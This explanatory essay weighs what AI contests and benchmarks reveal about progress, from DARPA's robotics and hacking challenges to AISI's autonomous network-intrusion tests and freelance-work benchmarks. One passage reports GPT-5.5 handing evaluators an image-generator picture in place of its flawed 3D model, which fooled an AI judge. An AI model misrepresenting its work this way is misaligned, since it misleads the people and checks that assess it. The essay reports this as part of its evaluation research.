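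The contest was a good indication of the problems humanoids would face. Its robots were worst at using their hands and staying upright, and Brooks included both weaknesses in a 2025 forecast. He expects the dexterity of robots in use to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. He also expects walking humanoids to remain too unsafe to be near people unless they use new kinds of mechanical systems.

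The contest should have discouraged anyone who expected humanoid workers within a few years of 2015. Like the driving contests, it was less useful for predicting when they would arrive or what would drive progress. Atkeson and colleagues thought the most cost-effective research would be on how people and robots work together, but Figure's recent gain came from better training data.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

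Brumley (2018) recalls that more than 100 entrants registered for DARPA's first hacking contest and that DARPA cut the seven finalists' computers off from any outside help, so people could not intervene.

The contest adapted a game called capture the flag, in which security experts search programs for hidden flaws and write repaired versions. On August 4, 2016, the seven machines played 96 rounds against each other in Las Vegas over about nine hours. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* describes the contest as the first such tournament for computers alone. The winner was Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure, a company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University. Mayhem relied on symbolic execution, an established mathematical technique for analyzing programs. *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* (Zurier, 2016) reports that Mayhem won even though it crashed after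 the halfway point.

DEF CON, a hacking convention in the same city, then invited Mayhem to play against 14 of the world's best human teams. Mayhem came last with 72,047 points, against 73,368 for the team just above it and 113,555 for the winners (LegitBS, 2016). LegitBS, which organized the game, added that Mayhem had pulled ahead of human teams many times during the game.

A lecturer at the security summer school ISSISP (2017) said the machines had shown that fully automated defense was possible, and had found and repaired some critical flaws in under five minutes. But the lecturer also said that they had missed many flaws and that human teams had beaten them easily.

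The contest was also limited because its organizers had customized the software and ran it on a special operating system. Winning did not show that Mayhem could protect the much larger programs that companies and hospitals use. It also was not evidence of general ability, since Mayhem could only analyze, attack and repair programs.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

For the next contest, DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, planted flaws in real open-source programs that critical infrastructure depends on. Competitors could use large language models, which had not been available in 2016, so organizers wrote most of the flaws by hand so that they would not already be in the models' training data. In the August 2025 final, seven systems worked for about 143 hours without human help.

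Results improved considerably in the year before the final:

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) originally counted 70 planted flaws in the final and later corrected the number to 63. Finding the real flaws is more impressive, since nobody had planted them. Teams also supplied 11 repairs for real flaws, all in Java programs.

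DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a task was any scored success, such as proving that a flaw existed, repairing it, or judging whether somebody else's report of a flaw was correct. The $152 figure is therefore too low as the cost of both finding and repairing a flaw. The seven teams spent $359,000 on computing in total, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they repaired. This overstates the cost of using one system, because the teams were all working on the same flaws.

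The scores reflected reliability as much as skill. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, and Trail of Bits came second with 219.4. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analyzed the records and found that much of the gap opened after close competitors' systems had stopped working. Another system produced more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a standard automated testing tool on the 63 planted flaws under ideal conditions, and it found 34. They concluded that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three. The contest was therefore better evidence that automated repair was becoming practical than that AI had matched the best human experts.

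### AI hacking in late 2026

The most striking results since then concern attack and come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI models can break into them unaided. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to get all the way through a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

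AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, called Zero Energy. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier test networks had contained a deliberate weakness for models to find, but AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network with no planted way in. The results came out on December 1:

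| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer", its chief executive wrote (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The models also built and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in these tests.

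Twelve successes out of 12 is good evidence that the model is reliable on this network. If its true success rate were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding all 12 times. But results from one network don't show how often the model would succeed against others, and the conditions were favorable. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching, that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Mayhem, by contrast, competed against skilled people.

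*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reported more mixed results in September from a test on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the challenges that Irregular rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any at the top difficulty level.

AI models have improved quickly at security tasks. AISI tracks the length of the tasks they can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long human experts would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

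### Lags and winning methods

The driving, robot and hacking contests had very different sequels:

| Contest | Year passed | What people inferred | Ordinary use | Did the winning method spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving contests | 2005 and 2007 | Driverless cars would be widely available within years | From 2020 in parts of Phoenix; still absent from most US cities | Partly. Lasers and prepared maps did, but learned software took over from many handwritten rules |
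| Robotics Challenge | 2015, with remote operators | Robots were slow, fell over and could not do much | Not yet | Mostly not. Newer robots rely much more on learning from data |
| Cyber Grand Challenge | 2016 | Full automation was possible, but people were much better | About 2025, with different methods | Only as a supporting technique |
| AI Cyber Challenge | 2025 | AI could find and repair real flaws cheaply | Within months, in some open-source projects | Language models did; it is too early to judge the custom systems around them |

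The years of ordinary use are rough, especially for hacking, where no single launch marks the change.

About nine years passed between Mayhem's win and automated tools that could repair real programs, not much less than the 13 years between Boss's win and the first public robotaxi service. But software is much faster to deploy once it works, because a program can be on thousands of computers the same day, while Waymo has to buy cars and map each new area.

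DARPA required the AI Cyber Challenge finalists to release their systems as open source, and four did so on the day of the results. One finalist's system, FuzzingBrain, has since found 62 flaws in 26 software projects, according to OpenSSF, a foundation that supports open-source security. KAIST's robot would have been much harder to distribute widely, even if it had been ready for Fukushima, because each one cost between $500,000 and $1 million by its chief designer's estimate.

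AI hacking ability also spreads quickly. AISI found in 2026 that the best openly downloadable models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had mostly been six to ten months. AISI cautions that the trend may not hold for the most recent jumps in ability.

Software developers can also practice on programs that people use, which is how the AI Cyber Challenge turned up 18 real flaws. A robot that turned a valve in Pomona did not help a nuclear plant. Failed software repairs also cause little delay, because a computer can try, test and discard one in minutes. The Atlas robot that several teams used in 2015 broke down every few hours or, at best, every few days. Human review can still slow software work, however. Zhang and colleagues spent two person-weeks checking AI-written repairs by hand, because a repair can pass every automatic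 test and still be wrong.

Winning methods often disappeared because a contest rewards whatever works best on a fixed date. Mayhem's builders used symbolic execution when no language model could do the job. By 2025, even the winning team used a variant of it as only one technique among many. A contest also rewards designs that fit the course. Knee wheels worked very well on the flat floors in Pomona, and relying on human operators was quicker than programming good judgment into a robot. Neither did much to solve the harder problem of getting a robot to work alone in an unfamiliar building.

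The replacement for Mayhem's approach came mostly from outside computer security. Companies developed language models for many purposes, and the models turned out to be good at finding and fixing security flaws. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent, the planted flaws from the 2025 final, along with proof that each flaw existed. It repaired 33 of the 63, while an agent designed for security repairs fixed 31.

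Such changes of method are another reason not to base a timeline on a contest result. A forecaster who studied Mayhem closely in 2016 could not have foreseen how quickly hacking ability would grow once another method took over. A similar change could bring useful humanoids sooner, and the jump from 9% to 56% in Figure's trials is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

Mayhem was as narrow as Deep Blue, but the models that broke into Zero Energy can also write essays and do mathematics. Their breadth is evident from that other work rather than from the break-in, which a specialized system might also have managed.

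## The employment test and its relatives

Each DARPA contest covered a small part of the work that people do for pay. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist and an early leader of AI research, proposed a test that covers nearly all of it. His employment test measures progress toward human-level AI by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. Other researchers have chosen single tasks or jobs, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen or earning a university degree. In a more recent version, an employer hires an AI for a few months without knowing it is an AI.

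### Nilsson's proposal

Nilsson published the idea of an employment test in the *AI Magazine* article "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" He argued that human-level AI would necessarily be able to do most of the tasks people do for pay, and he wanted to replace the Turing test with a test of that ability. Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* reproduces the central passages. To pass the test, AI programs would have to "perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". Until then, the fraction of those jobs they could do acceptably would measure AI's progress.

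Nilsson listed 22 occupations as examples, including computer programmer, paralegal, geographer, marriage counselor, home health aide, dishwasher and roofer's helper. Some take years of training, while most adults could start others almost at once. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson (2008) credits the list to America's Job Bank, which had more than 1,500 entries. He expected some colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult. He answered by asking them what they thought human-level AI meant, since "humans do all of those things".

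Nilsson's article first requires machines to perform jobs but later weakens that requirement, as MIRI points out. Nilsson expected many of the jobs of 2005 to disappear, as making buggy whips had, so he decided that showing "the capability to automate them" would be enough. Under this version, a job counts even if no employer has replaced anyone.

To reach the goal, Nilsson preferred "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than a special-purpose program for each job. Such a system would start with a basic set of built-in abilities and learn the rest.

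Some later accounts make the test much easier. A 2024 copy of Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* describes the test as a machine doing "an economically important job" at least as well as people do. A system with one narrow skill could pass that version, whereas Nilsson meant the share of all jobs that machines could do.

His argument rests on three premises:

- Any system with human-level AI could do most paid jobs.
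- Any system that could do most paid jobs would have human-level AI.
- The fraction of jobs that machines can do shows how close AI is to the human level.

Nilsson was less explicit about the middle premise than about the other two. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, states it explicitly in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023). On his reading, we should credit an AI with human-level general intelligence once it has made people obsolete in most of the practical things they do.

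### Would a general AI be able to do most jobs?

No single person could do every job on Nilsson's list. A surgeon who cannot repair a small engine still has general intelligence, so it seems unfair to expect a machine to do both. In his 2013 essay on AGI for MIRI, Luke Muehlhauser raised this objection to his own version of the test. He replied that an unusually gifted person might qualify for nearly all the jobs if they could spend a lifetime training for each one. A general AI with an excellent memory and no need for sleep could train much faster.

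Nilsson's preference for teachable systems suggests a better reply. People don't know how to do most jobs, but they can learn many of them, so it would be fair to require that a system can learn a randomly chosen job in about the time a suitable person would need. A system would then need less knowledge in advance and more ability to learn, which is closer to what people usually mean by general intelligence.

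Physical work is a bigger problem for the premise. By a rough count, nine of the 22 sample jobs consist mainly of it, including the dishwasher's, the farm worker's and the roofer's helper's. A system with every intellectual ability but no body could do at most 13 of the 22, or 59%. That would narrowly count as "most" on this sample but could easily fall short on another. Morris and colleagues define general AI without physical tasks, and under that definition, failing at roofing wouldn't show that a system lacks general AI. Restricting the test to work that people can do at a computer would avoid such misleading failures.

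Other critics have argued that human-level AI is the wrong goal. In *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, Nilsson (2010) reports Pat Hayes and Ken Ford's view that programs already outperform people in many areas and that there is no shortage of humans. They also pointed out that airplanes do not imitate birds. Nilsson answered that employers would always want machines that could do people's work more cheaply, and that scientists would keep building models of the brain to understand it.

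Hayes and Ford are right that a machine can be useful without fitting into any existing job. But that does not affect the premise, because a system that could do most intellectual work could also do the existing jobs, even if its owners had better uses for it.

### Could a bundle of narrow programs pass?

A set of 1,500 separate programs, one for each job in the Job Bank, sold under a single name, would pass the employment test as Nilsson worded it. Muehlhauser described something similar, a "Kludge AI" that combines many of the best narrow programs. He did not count it as general, because it would not necessarily transfer what it learned in one area to another.

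Nilsson's advice to researchers to build teachable systems would rule out such a package, but he did not make teachability a condition for passing. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) come closer to doing so in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. They adopt Nilsson's goal and require that a system take on new tasks without reprogramming, with any changes to its structure made by the system itself. They contrast this with IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Moving Watson to insurance or call-center work would have taken significant reprogramming, which they compare to giving a person brain surgery before every new kind of task.

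Nilsson had included a similar condition in a challenge he set in 1996. A robot would run errands in an ordinary office building, doing any task the occupants could reasonably expect of a machine with its sensors and limbs. It would have to work for a year without returning to the factory for reprogramming. Nilsson thought its builders could not anticipate every request, so the robot would have to plan and learn.

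A system may still use narrow programs. In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) expected programs of general competence to use specialized ones as tools, much as people do. An AI agent that uses a spreadsheet is like an accountant who uses one. The agent's success is evidence of general ability if it chose the tool and worked out how to use it, but much weaker evidence if an engineer connected it to the spreadsheet for that particular job.

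Testers could also include jobs that did not exist when the developers built the system. A package of 1,500 programs would fail at all of them, while a teachable system would have a fair chance. The premise that doing most jobs requires general intelligence is quite plausible with that addition, but without it the premise depends on how hard it is in practice to write so many programs.

### What the fraction measures

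The premise that the fraction of jobs shows how close AI is to the human level is the weakest of the three. A job consists of many tasks, and failing at one essential task can be enough to lose it. Suppose that every job has ten essential tasks and that the tasks a machine can do are scattered at random among jobs. A machine that can do a fraction *p* of all tasks can then do *p*^10 of all jobs:

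| Share of tasks the machine can do | Share of whole jobs it can do |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The share of jobs that AI can do stays close to zero for most of the way to human-level AI and then rises steeply. A forecaster who extrapolated from the early figures would expect human-level AI far too late. The rise could be even more sudden because real tasks are not randomly distributed and some abilities matter to many jobs.

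Even a thorough list of tasks can miss part of a job because, as the psychologist Phillip Ackerman observes in *Abilities and skills*, many jobs include tasks peculiar to one worker or one day. He recommends comparing people and machines on single tasks first, then adding more until they approximate a job. This is sensible for researchers, but the table shows why a machine that scores well on tasks may still score poorly on jobs.

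Jobs also change as machines take over parts of them. The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* recounts that when cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, banks opened more branches and employed more tellers. The tellers counted fewer bills and spent more time selling services. A machine that could do the earlier version of a teller's job might not be able to do the later one.

This can hide progress. Suppose machines learn to do 40 of an economy's 100 jobs, and the people who held those jobs move into 40 new ones that machines cannot do. Machines can then do none of the jobs people now hold, 40% of those on the original list, and 29% of those on a combined list of 140. A fixed list solves the problem for a few years, but then fills up with obsolete jobs. It is better to report two figures, one for a fixed list and one for new jobs. Nilsson expected that machines would be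 able to do many of the new jobs too, as he explained in Pacific Standard's *The Future of Work*.

Actual employment is a poor measure of what machines can do because adoption also depends on wages, laws and taste. As Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) puts it, amazing models will have minimal economic impact "if nobody uses them". The research group AI Impacts gives the example of waiters. If a few customers insist on human waiters, machines cannot entirely replace them, however capable the machines are. Nilsson deals with such cases by asking whether jobs could be automated rather than whether they have been, but he doesn't settle how much the automation may cost. A system that could do a paralegal's work for $5,000 an hour would not replace any paralegals.

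The result also depends heavily on what counts as "acceptably". Fortune's *MIT finds AI mostly produces minimally sufficient work* (2026) describes a study that scored AI's work from 1 to 9. In late 2025, models reached a 7, or usable without edits, on about 65% of tasks. Their chance of reaching a 9, or "superior", never exceeded 50% at any task length. Employers would therefore report very different fractions for the same models depending on whether they needed usable or superior work.

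### Jobs, hours and wages

Nilsson did not say how to weight the jobs. Consider an invented town with 100 workers in five of his occupations, and an AI that can do the three office jobs but neither of the physical ones:

| Occupation | Workers | Weekly hours each | Hourly wage | Can the AI do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmer | 10 | 40 | $60 | Yes |
| Paralegal | 10 | 40 | $30 | Yes |
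| Proofreader | 5 | 20 | $25 | Yes |
| Dishwasher | 40 | 25 | $15 | No |
| Home health aide | 35 | 30 | $16 | No |

The AI can do three of the five occupations, or 60%. Its share is 25% by number of workers (25 of 100), 31% by hours (900 of 2,950) and 55% by wages ($38,500 of $70,300). Whether it can do "most" of the town's work therefore depends on the measure. OpenAI's definition of AGI refers to "most economically valuable work", which seems closest to weighting by wages. That weighting favors an AI that is good at highly paid office jobs.

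Another drawback of wages is that automation can change them. If competition from the AI halves the programmers' pay to $30 an hour, the AI's share by wages falls from 55% to 45%, even though its abilities have not changed. A measure based on wages should therefore use those from a year before the AI arrived. Hours are steadier and come closer to measuring how much human work a machine could do, while wages are better for estimating the money at stake.

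### Vocational exams for machines

Showing that a machine *could* do a job is harder than counting the jobs machines already do. Muehlhauser suggested drawing up a standard list of economically important jobs and setting an exam for each. The exam for a truck driver might be the written and driving tests for a US commercial license. Developers could then test a system on all the exams without waiting for anyone to employ it.

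Ackerman made a similar proposal in a 2021 volume from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). He argues against giving machines intelligence tests, because even in people these only help predict who will learn a job such as plumbing, not who can already do it. During the First World War, testers used "trade tests" to find recruits who could start work at once as mechanics, cooks or barbers. The best of these tests had recruits demonstrate their skills in practice.

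Some licensing exams still work this way. New York's practical exam for barbers covers 14 areas, and the one on haircutting includes tapering the hair at the nape. Ackerman recommends looking for jobs whose exams combine questions with a practical demonstration, asking experts to group the jobs by the skills they need, and sampling from each group. This would make it harder for a developer to pass by concentrating on a few similar occupations.

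Ackerman acknowledges several drawbacks. Licensing exams establish minimum competence, so they cannot show which of two successful candidates is better. They also don't test tacit knowledge, which people use but can't put into words, for example when motivating a particular employee. Testers would have to decide which tools to allow, since a human dentist would also struggle without X-rays. Finally, a job that people learn with little training may still be hard for a machine. Clearing restaurant tables is easy to learn for anyone with ordinary human skills, but it can be very hard for a robot.

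The computer scientist Ernest Davis is more skeptical in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, a chapter in the same volume. Examiners design human tests to tell people apart, so they leave out what nearly everyone can do. Davis gives the example of a program that can explain what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts, but cannot tell whether a watermelon can be folded. He adds that programs may fail when a question changes in a way no person would notice, that exams rarely reward admitting ignorance, and that a program may occasionally make a disastrous mistake that no human would.

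Davis was writing about systems of the GPT-3 era, and today's chatbots can answer questions about watermelons, but his argument still applies to other abilities that examiners take for granted. No licensing exam checks whether a paralegal will remember next week what a client said today, because every human candidate will remember at least some of it. GPT-5 might have done well on the exam but still been bad at the job, because Hendrycks and colleagues scored it at zero for storing new long-term memories.

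Practical exams partly answer this objection, because a candidate cannot give a good haircut by recognizing the right answer. But they are still too short to reveal rare mistakes. If a system makes a disastrous error with one client in 1,000, an exam with 20 clients has a 98% chance of missing it. A job serving 1,000 clients would have about a 63% chance of exposing it.

The OECD next surveyed experts online for *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2*, asking how well AI and robots would perform 13 tasks from six occupations. The report notes that computer scientists often know little about such tasks. The experts' ratings are informed guesses rather than results from testing machines.

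### Coffee, college and care work

According to MIRI, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted in 2007 that no robot would ever make coffee in a home it had not seen before. Goertzel and colleagues turned this into the coffee test in 2012. A robot has to enter an average American house, identify the coffee machine, work out what its buttons do and find the coffee in the cabinet. Foresight Institute treats this as a special case of Nilsson's employment test, since a housekeeper's job includes making coffee and much more.

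Robots can now do some parts of Wozniak's coffee test. *RoboColosseum* (2026) tested five AI models on a robot arm that did simple jobs such as stacking bowls and standing a bottle upright. The average success rate was 82% for the best model and 37% for the worst. The best model succeeded 72% of the time at putting a cube in a drawer. Figure's trials in unfamiliar homes come closer to Wozniak's conditions, but those robots did not have to work out how to use a stranger's coffee machine.

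A pass would be good evidence that a robot can search a home and handle unfamiliar objects. It would be weaker evidence of general AI, because a company could train a robot on thousands of kitchens and coffee machines, as Waymo trains its cars on hundreds of millions of miles. Asking the robot on arrival to do a chore its developers had not expected would make that preparation less useful.

Goertzel's robot college student test requires a robot to enroll at a human university, "take classes in the same way as humans" and get its degree. According to the 2024 Wikipedia copy, language models could already pass degree-level exams without attending any classes, which does not satisfy the test. A model that has read the textbooks before the first lecture can pass the final exam without learning anything during the course. A student also has to build on earlier courses over several years and take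 part in laboratory and group work. A university could test learning more fairly with a subject that was not in the model's training data.

Rodney Brooks has suggested tests based on children as well as adults. Nilsson quotes his list of four abilities AI should acquire: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. The list helps explain why progress has been so uneven. Chatbots write far better than any four-year-old, but robots are still clumsy with their hands.

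In 2018 Brooks also proposed two adult jobs. The care worker is a robot that looks after an elderly person at home, and the logistics planner is a program that works out how to organize a service. The care worker needs all four of the childhood abilities, so if Brooks is right that robots' dexterity will stay poor beyond 2036, no robot will be able to do the job for at least a decade. Current AI agents have a much better chance at the planner's job because it doesn't require a body. But the planner still needs to understand how patients or customers will behave, which it can easily get wrong.

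### Hiring an AI on trial

*Beyond the Turing Test*, from the newsletter Am I Stronger Yet?, suggests asking whether an AI can "hold down a job". Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes a specific test, which he calls the economic Turing test. An employer contracts an agent for one or three months to do a particular job. If the agent turns out to be a machine, it has passed for that role, according to the summary in Podcasts Distilled's *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars*. Mann would then count the jobs AI can pass for, weighted by pay, to judge whether it has become transformative. He thinks AI is likely to be transformative by 2027 or 2028, according to Lenny's Newsletter, though his company sells such agents and has an interest in the answer.

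A trial of several months tests much of what exams leave out. The agent has to deal with unplanned tasks, remember what happened last week and pick up the unwritten habits of a workplace. Rare mistakes have more time to appear. The employer also judges the work without knowing whether a person or a machine did it, which prevents prejudice either way. Benchmarks such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are partial versions of this test. They compare AI's work with that of professionals, but on separate assignments, without the continuity of a job.

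However, the secrecy in Mann's version means that an agent might do excellent work and still fail because it gave itself away, by answering a long email in four seconds or being unable to attend a meeting in person. Goertzel notes that Nilsson cared only whether a machine could do useful things, not whether it could fool anyone. Mann's version brings back some of the acting that made the Turing test hard to interpret.

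False passes are also possible, because some employers barely check a contractor's work in the first month and some remote jobs are so repetitive that a narrow program could do them. A single pass is therefore good evidence that a system can do one job, but only modest evidence of general ability. It would be stronger evidence of general ability if somebody other than the developer picked the jobs at random, included a few new occupations, and let the same system learn each one without reprogramming.

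Testers could still have employers judge the work blind without deceiving anyone. Employers would agree in advance that some of their contractors might be machines. A go-between would pass on messages at a human pace and hide the workers' identities until the employer had rated their work. This would still exclude jobs that depend on meeting people, but an agent would no longer have to pretend to be human.

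## Benchmarks built from paid work

Hiring an AI on trial takes months and tests only one job at a time. Three recent benchmarks collect hundreds of assignments so researchers can give the same work to every new AI agent (a model that works over many steps with tools such as a browser). The Remote Labor Index uses projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. OpenAI's GDPval has tasks that experts wrote for 44 occupations. APEX-Agents covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law.

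In October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index's projects to a professional standard. By November 2026, the figure was 41.3%. What this rise means for freelancers or for general AI depends on how the work in the benchmarks is chosen and judged.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, built the Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and dropped those that involved physical labor, took a long time to show results or produced work that evaluators could not easily inspect in a browser. This left 43 categories.

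The researchers then paid freelancers an average of $41 per project for samples of past work. Each sample included a brief, any files needed for the job and the finished product. They gathered 550 projects from 358 freelancers, rejected many, added a few from elsewhere and ended up with 240 projects in 23 categories. These include architectural plans, animated advertisements, music and data analysis. The average project took the professional 28.9 hours, but a few very long ones raise that figure. The median time was 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. The researchers keep all but ten projects private so that developers cannot train models on them.

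The main score is the automation rate, the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. Evaluators look at the brief and both versions and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's. In the original study, three people judged each project and the majority decided. Individual evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliability because almost all the AI work failed. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time. However, the researchers rechecked every piece of AI work that had passed.

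The Remote Labor Index also totals the original prices of the projects each agent completed. Manus, the best agent in October 2025, completed 2.5% of the projects but would have earned only $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, because it succeeded mostly on cheaper projects.

### One project from brief to verdict

One client had an engagement ring with an emerald-cut (rectangular) stone and wanted to see it with a marquise cut (a pointed oval). The client requested a new 3D model and photorealistic images in rose and yellow gold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows what three AI models produced for this job in July 2026.

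Each agent received the brief and a picture of the original ring with a table of its specifications. It worked on a Linux computer with more than 30 professional programs, including the 3D design tools Blender and FreeCAD, and had up to 24 hours. When the agent had a version ready, a second AI agent, acting as a critic, opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent them back with corrections. This continued until the critic approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. The agents had no client to answer questions or comment on a draft.

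Human evaluators compared the results with the professional's ring. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but on closer inspection its prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, were crude and rounded. The Center for AI Safety concluded that a client would not accept it. A mostly correct ring adds nothing to the automation rate, even though a jeweler might have needed only an hour to fix the prongs.

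Paying people to make these judgments is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace them with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until its pass rate on four older models matched the human rate of about 3%. The judge then passed 17.9% of the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while people passed 6.25%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. In a project to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a view of its misshapen 3D model. An evaluator could discover this only by opening the 3D model in the right program, and AI agents are still bad at using such programs. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it may be useful for comparing them.

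### GDPval and APEX-Agents

To build GDPval, OpenAI took the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP and picked 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). Experts then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in total. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a price quote that meets World Health Organization standards, which the agent has to find online. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the better one or declare a tie.

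A GDPval score is the share of wins and ties. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score, 74%, made up of 60% wins and 14% ties. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, in which an AI judge compares models with each other. It includes no human work, so it cannot show how close a model is to professional quality.

In November, Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Opus 5.5 was still ahead of the newer Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA. On the Remote Labor Index, however, Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as Opus 5.5. Either the two benchmarks require quite different abilities or GDPval-AA's AI judge misses faults that people notice.

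In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) consider it a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP. They expect the best models to matter most in a few fields, such as chip design and cybersecurity, and their own benchmark leaves out industries like government and real estate. This narrower selection makes sense for tracking where expensive models are worth paying for. For a milestone on the way to general AI, GDPval's breadth is an advantage because it makes a system without general ability less likely to pass.

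Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with work by experts, designed APEX-Agents to be messier. Each of its 480 tasks comes with folders of files, many of them irrelevant. In one task, the agent must decide whether a company's data breach exposed personal data as defined by European privacy law. The folders also contain another client's files and privacy laws from outside Europe. An AI judge checks the answer against a list of facts, which is more reasonable here than for a ring because about 90% of the tasks require only a written answer. But Mercor revised the tasks to make them harder for AI models, so they may not be typical of work in the three professions.

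| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 | 1,320 | 480 |
| Where they come from | Mostly past freelance projects | Experts wrote them | Experts wrote them |
| Average time for a professional | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Who judges | People, against a professional's work | People, against a professional's work | An AI, against a list of facts |
| Top score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |
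| Later score | 41.3% (November) | – | 75.5% (September, revised version) |

The September figure for APEX-Agents is Claude Sonnet 5.5's score, as reported in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Mercor had by then moved to version 1.1 of the benchmark, so some of the apparent rise from 30% may come from changes to the test.

### The rise in scores

The Remote Labor Index has the clearest record, because its projects have stayed the same:

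| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Equivalent number of projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

With only 240 projects, the difference between 6 and 10 could easily be due to chance, but the later increases are much too large for that. The November score comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

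新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that US export controls interrupted Fable 5's test after 218 projects. The 16.1% score given in many news stories was its success rate on those projects. If it had failed all 22 remaining projects, its score would have been 14.6%. The Center for AI Safety later changed the figure to 15.8%, which is consistent with three successes among those 22.

The first agents often failed in obvious ways. Mazeika and colleagues classified the faults in about 400 evaluations and found poor quality in 46% of the work, missing parts in 36% and corrupted or unusable files in 18%. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of the eight-minute one requested. The few successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and simple web graphics. By July, according to the Center for AI Safety, animations were smoother and floor plans more accurate, but the work still usually fell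 short of a professional's.

In the July results, AI success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time professionals needed for a project increased. Agents could finish in minutes some digital art and coding work that would have taken a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a video game by playing it. A claim that an AI can do "29-hour projects" is therefore misleading if it suggests that the AI can also do most shorter ones.

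### How much better conditions helped

Some of the rise came from testing the models under better conditions. In the first tests of the Remote Labor Index, agents had one hour for projects that had taken people 29 hours on average, and their computers had little of the relevant software. Brand and Burnham point out that Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 do not run on Linux, so agents had to use weaker substitutes. One scaffold encouraged them to use a video generator that garbled text. GPT-5 scored 1.7% with one scaffold and 0.8% with another, though these scores represent only four and two projects.

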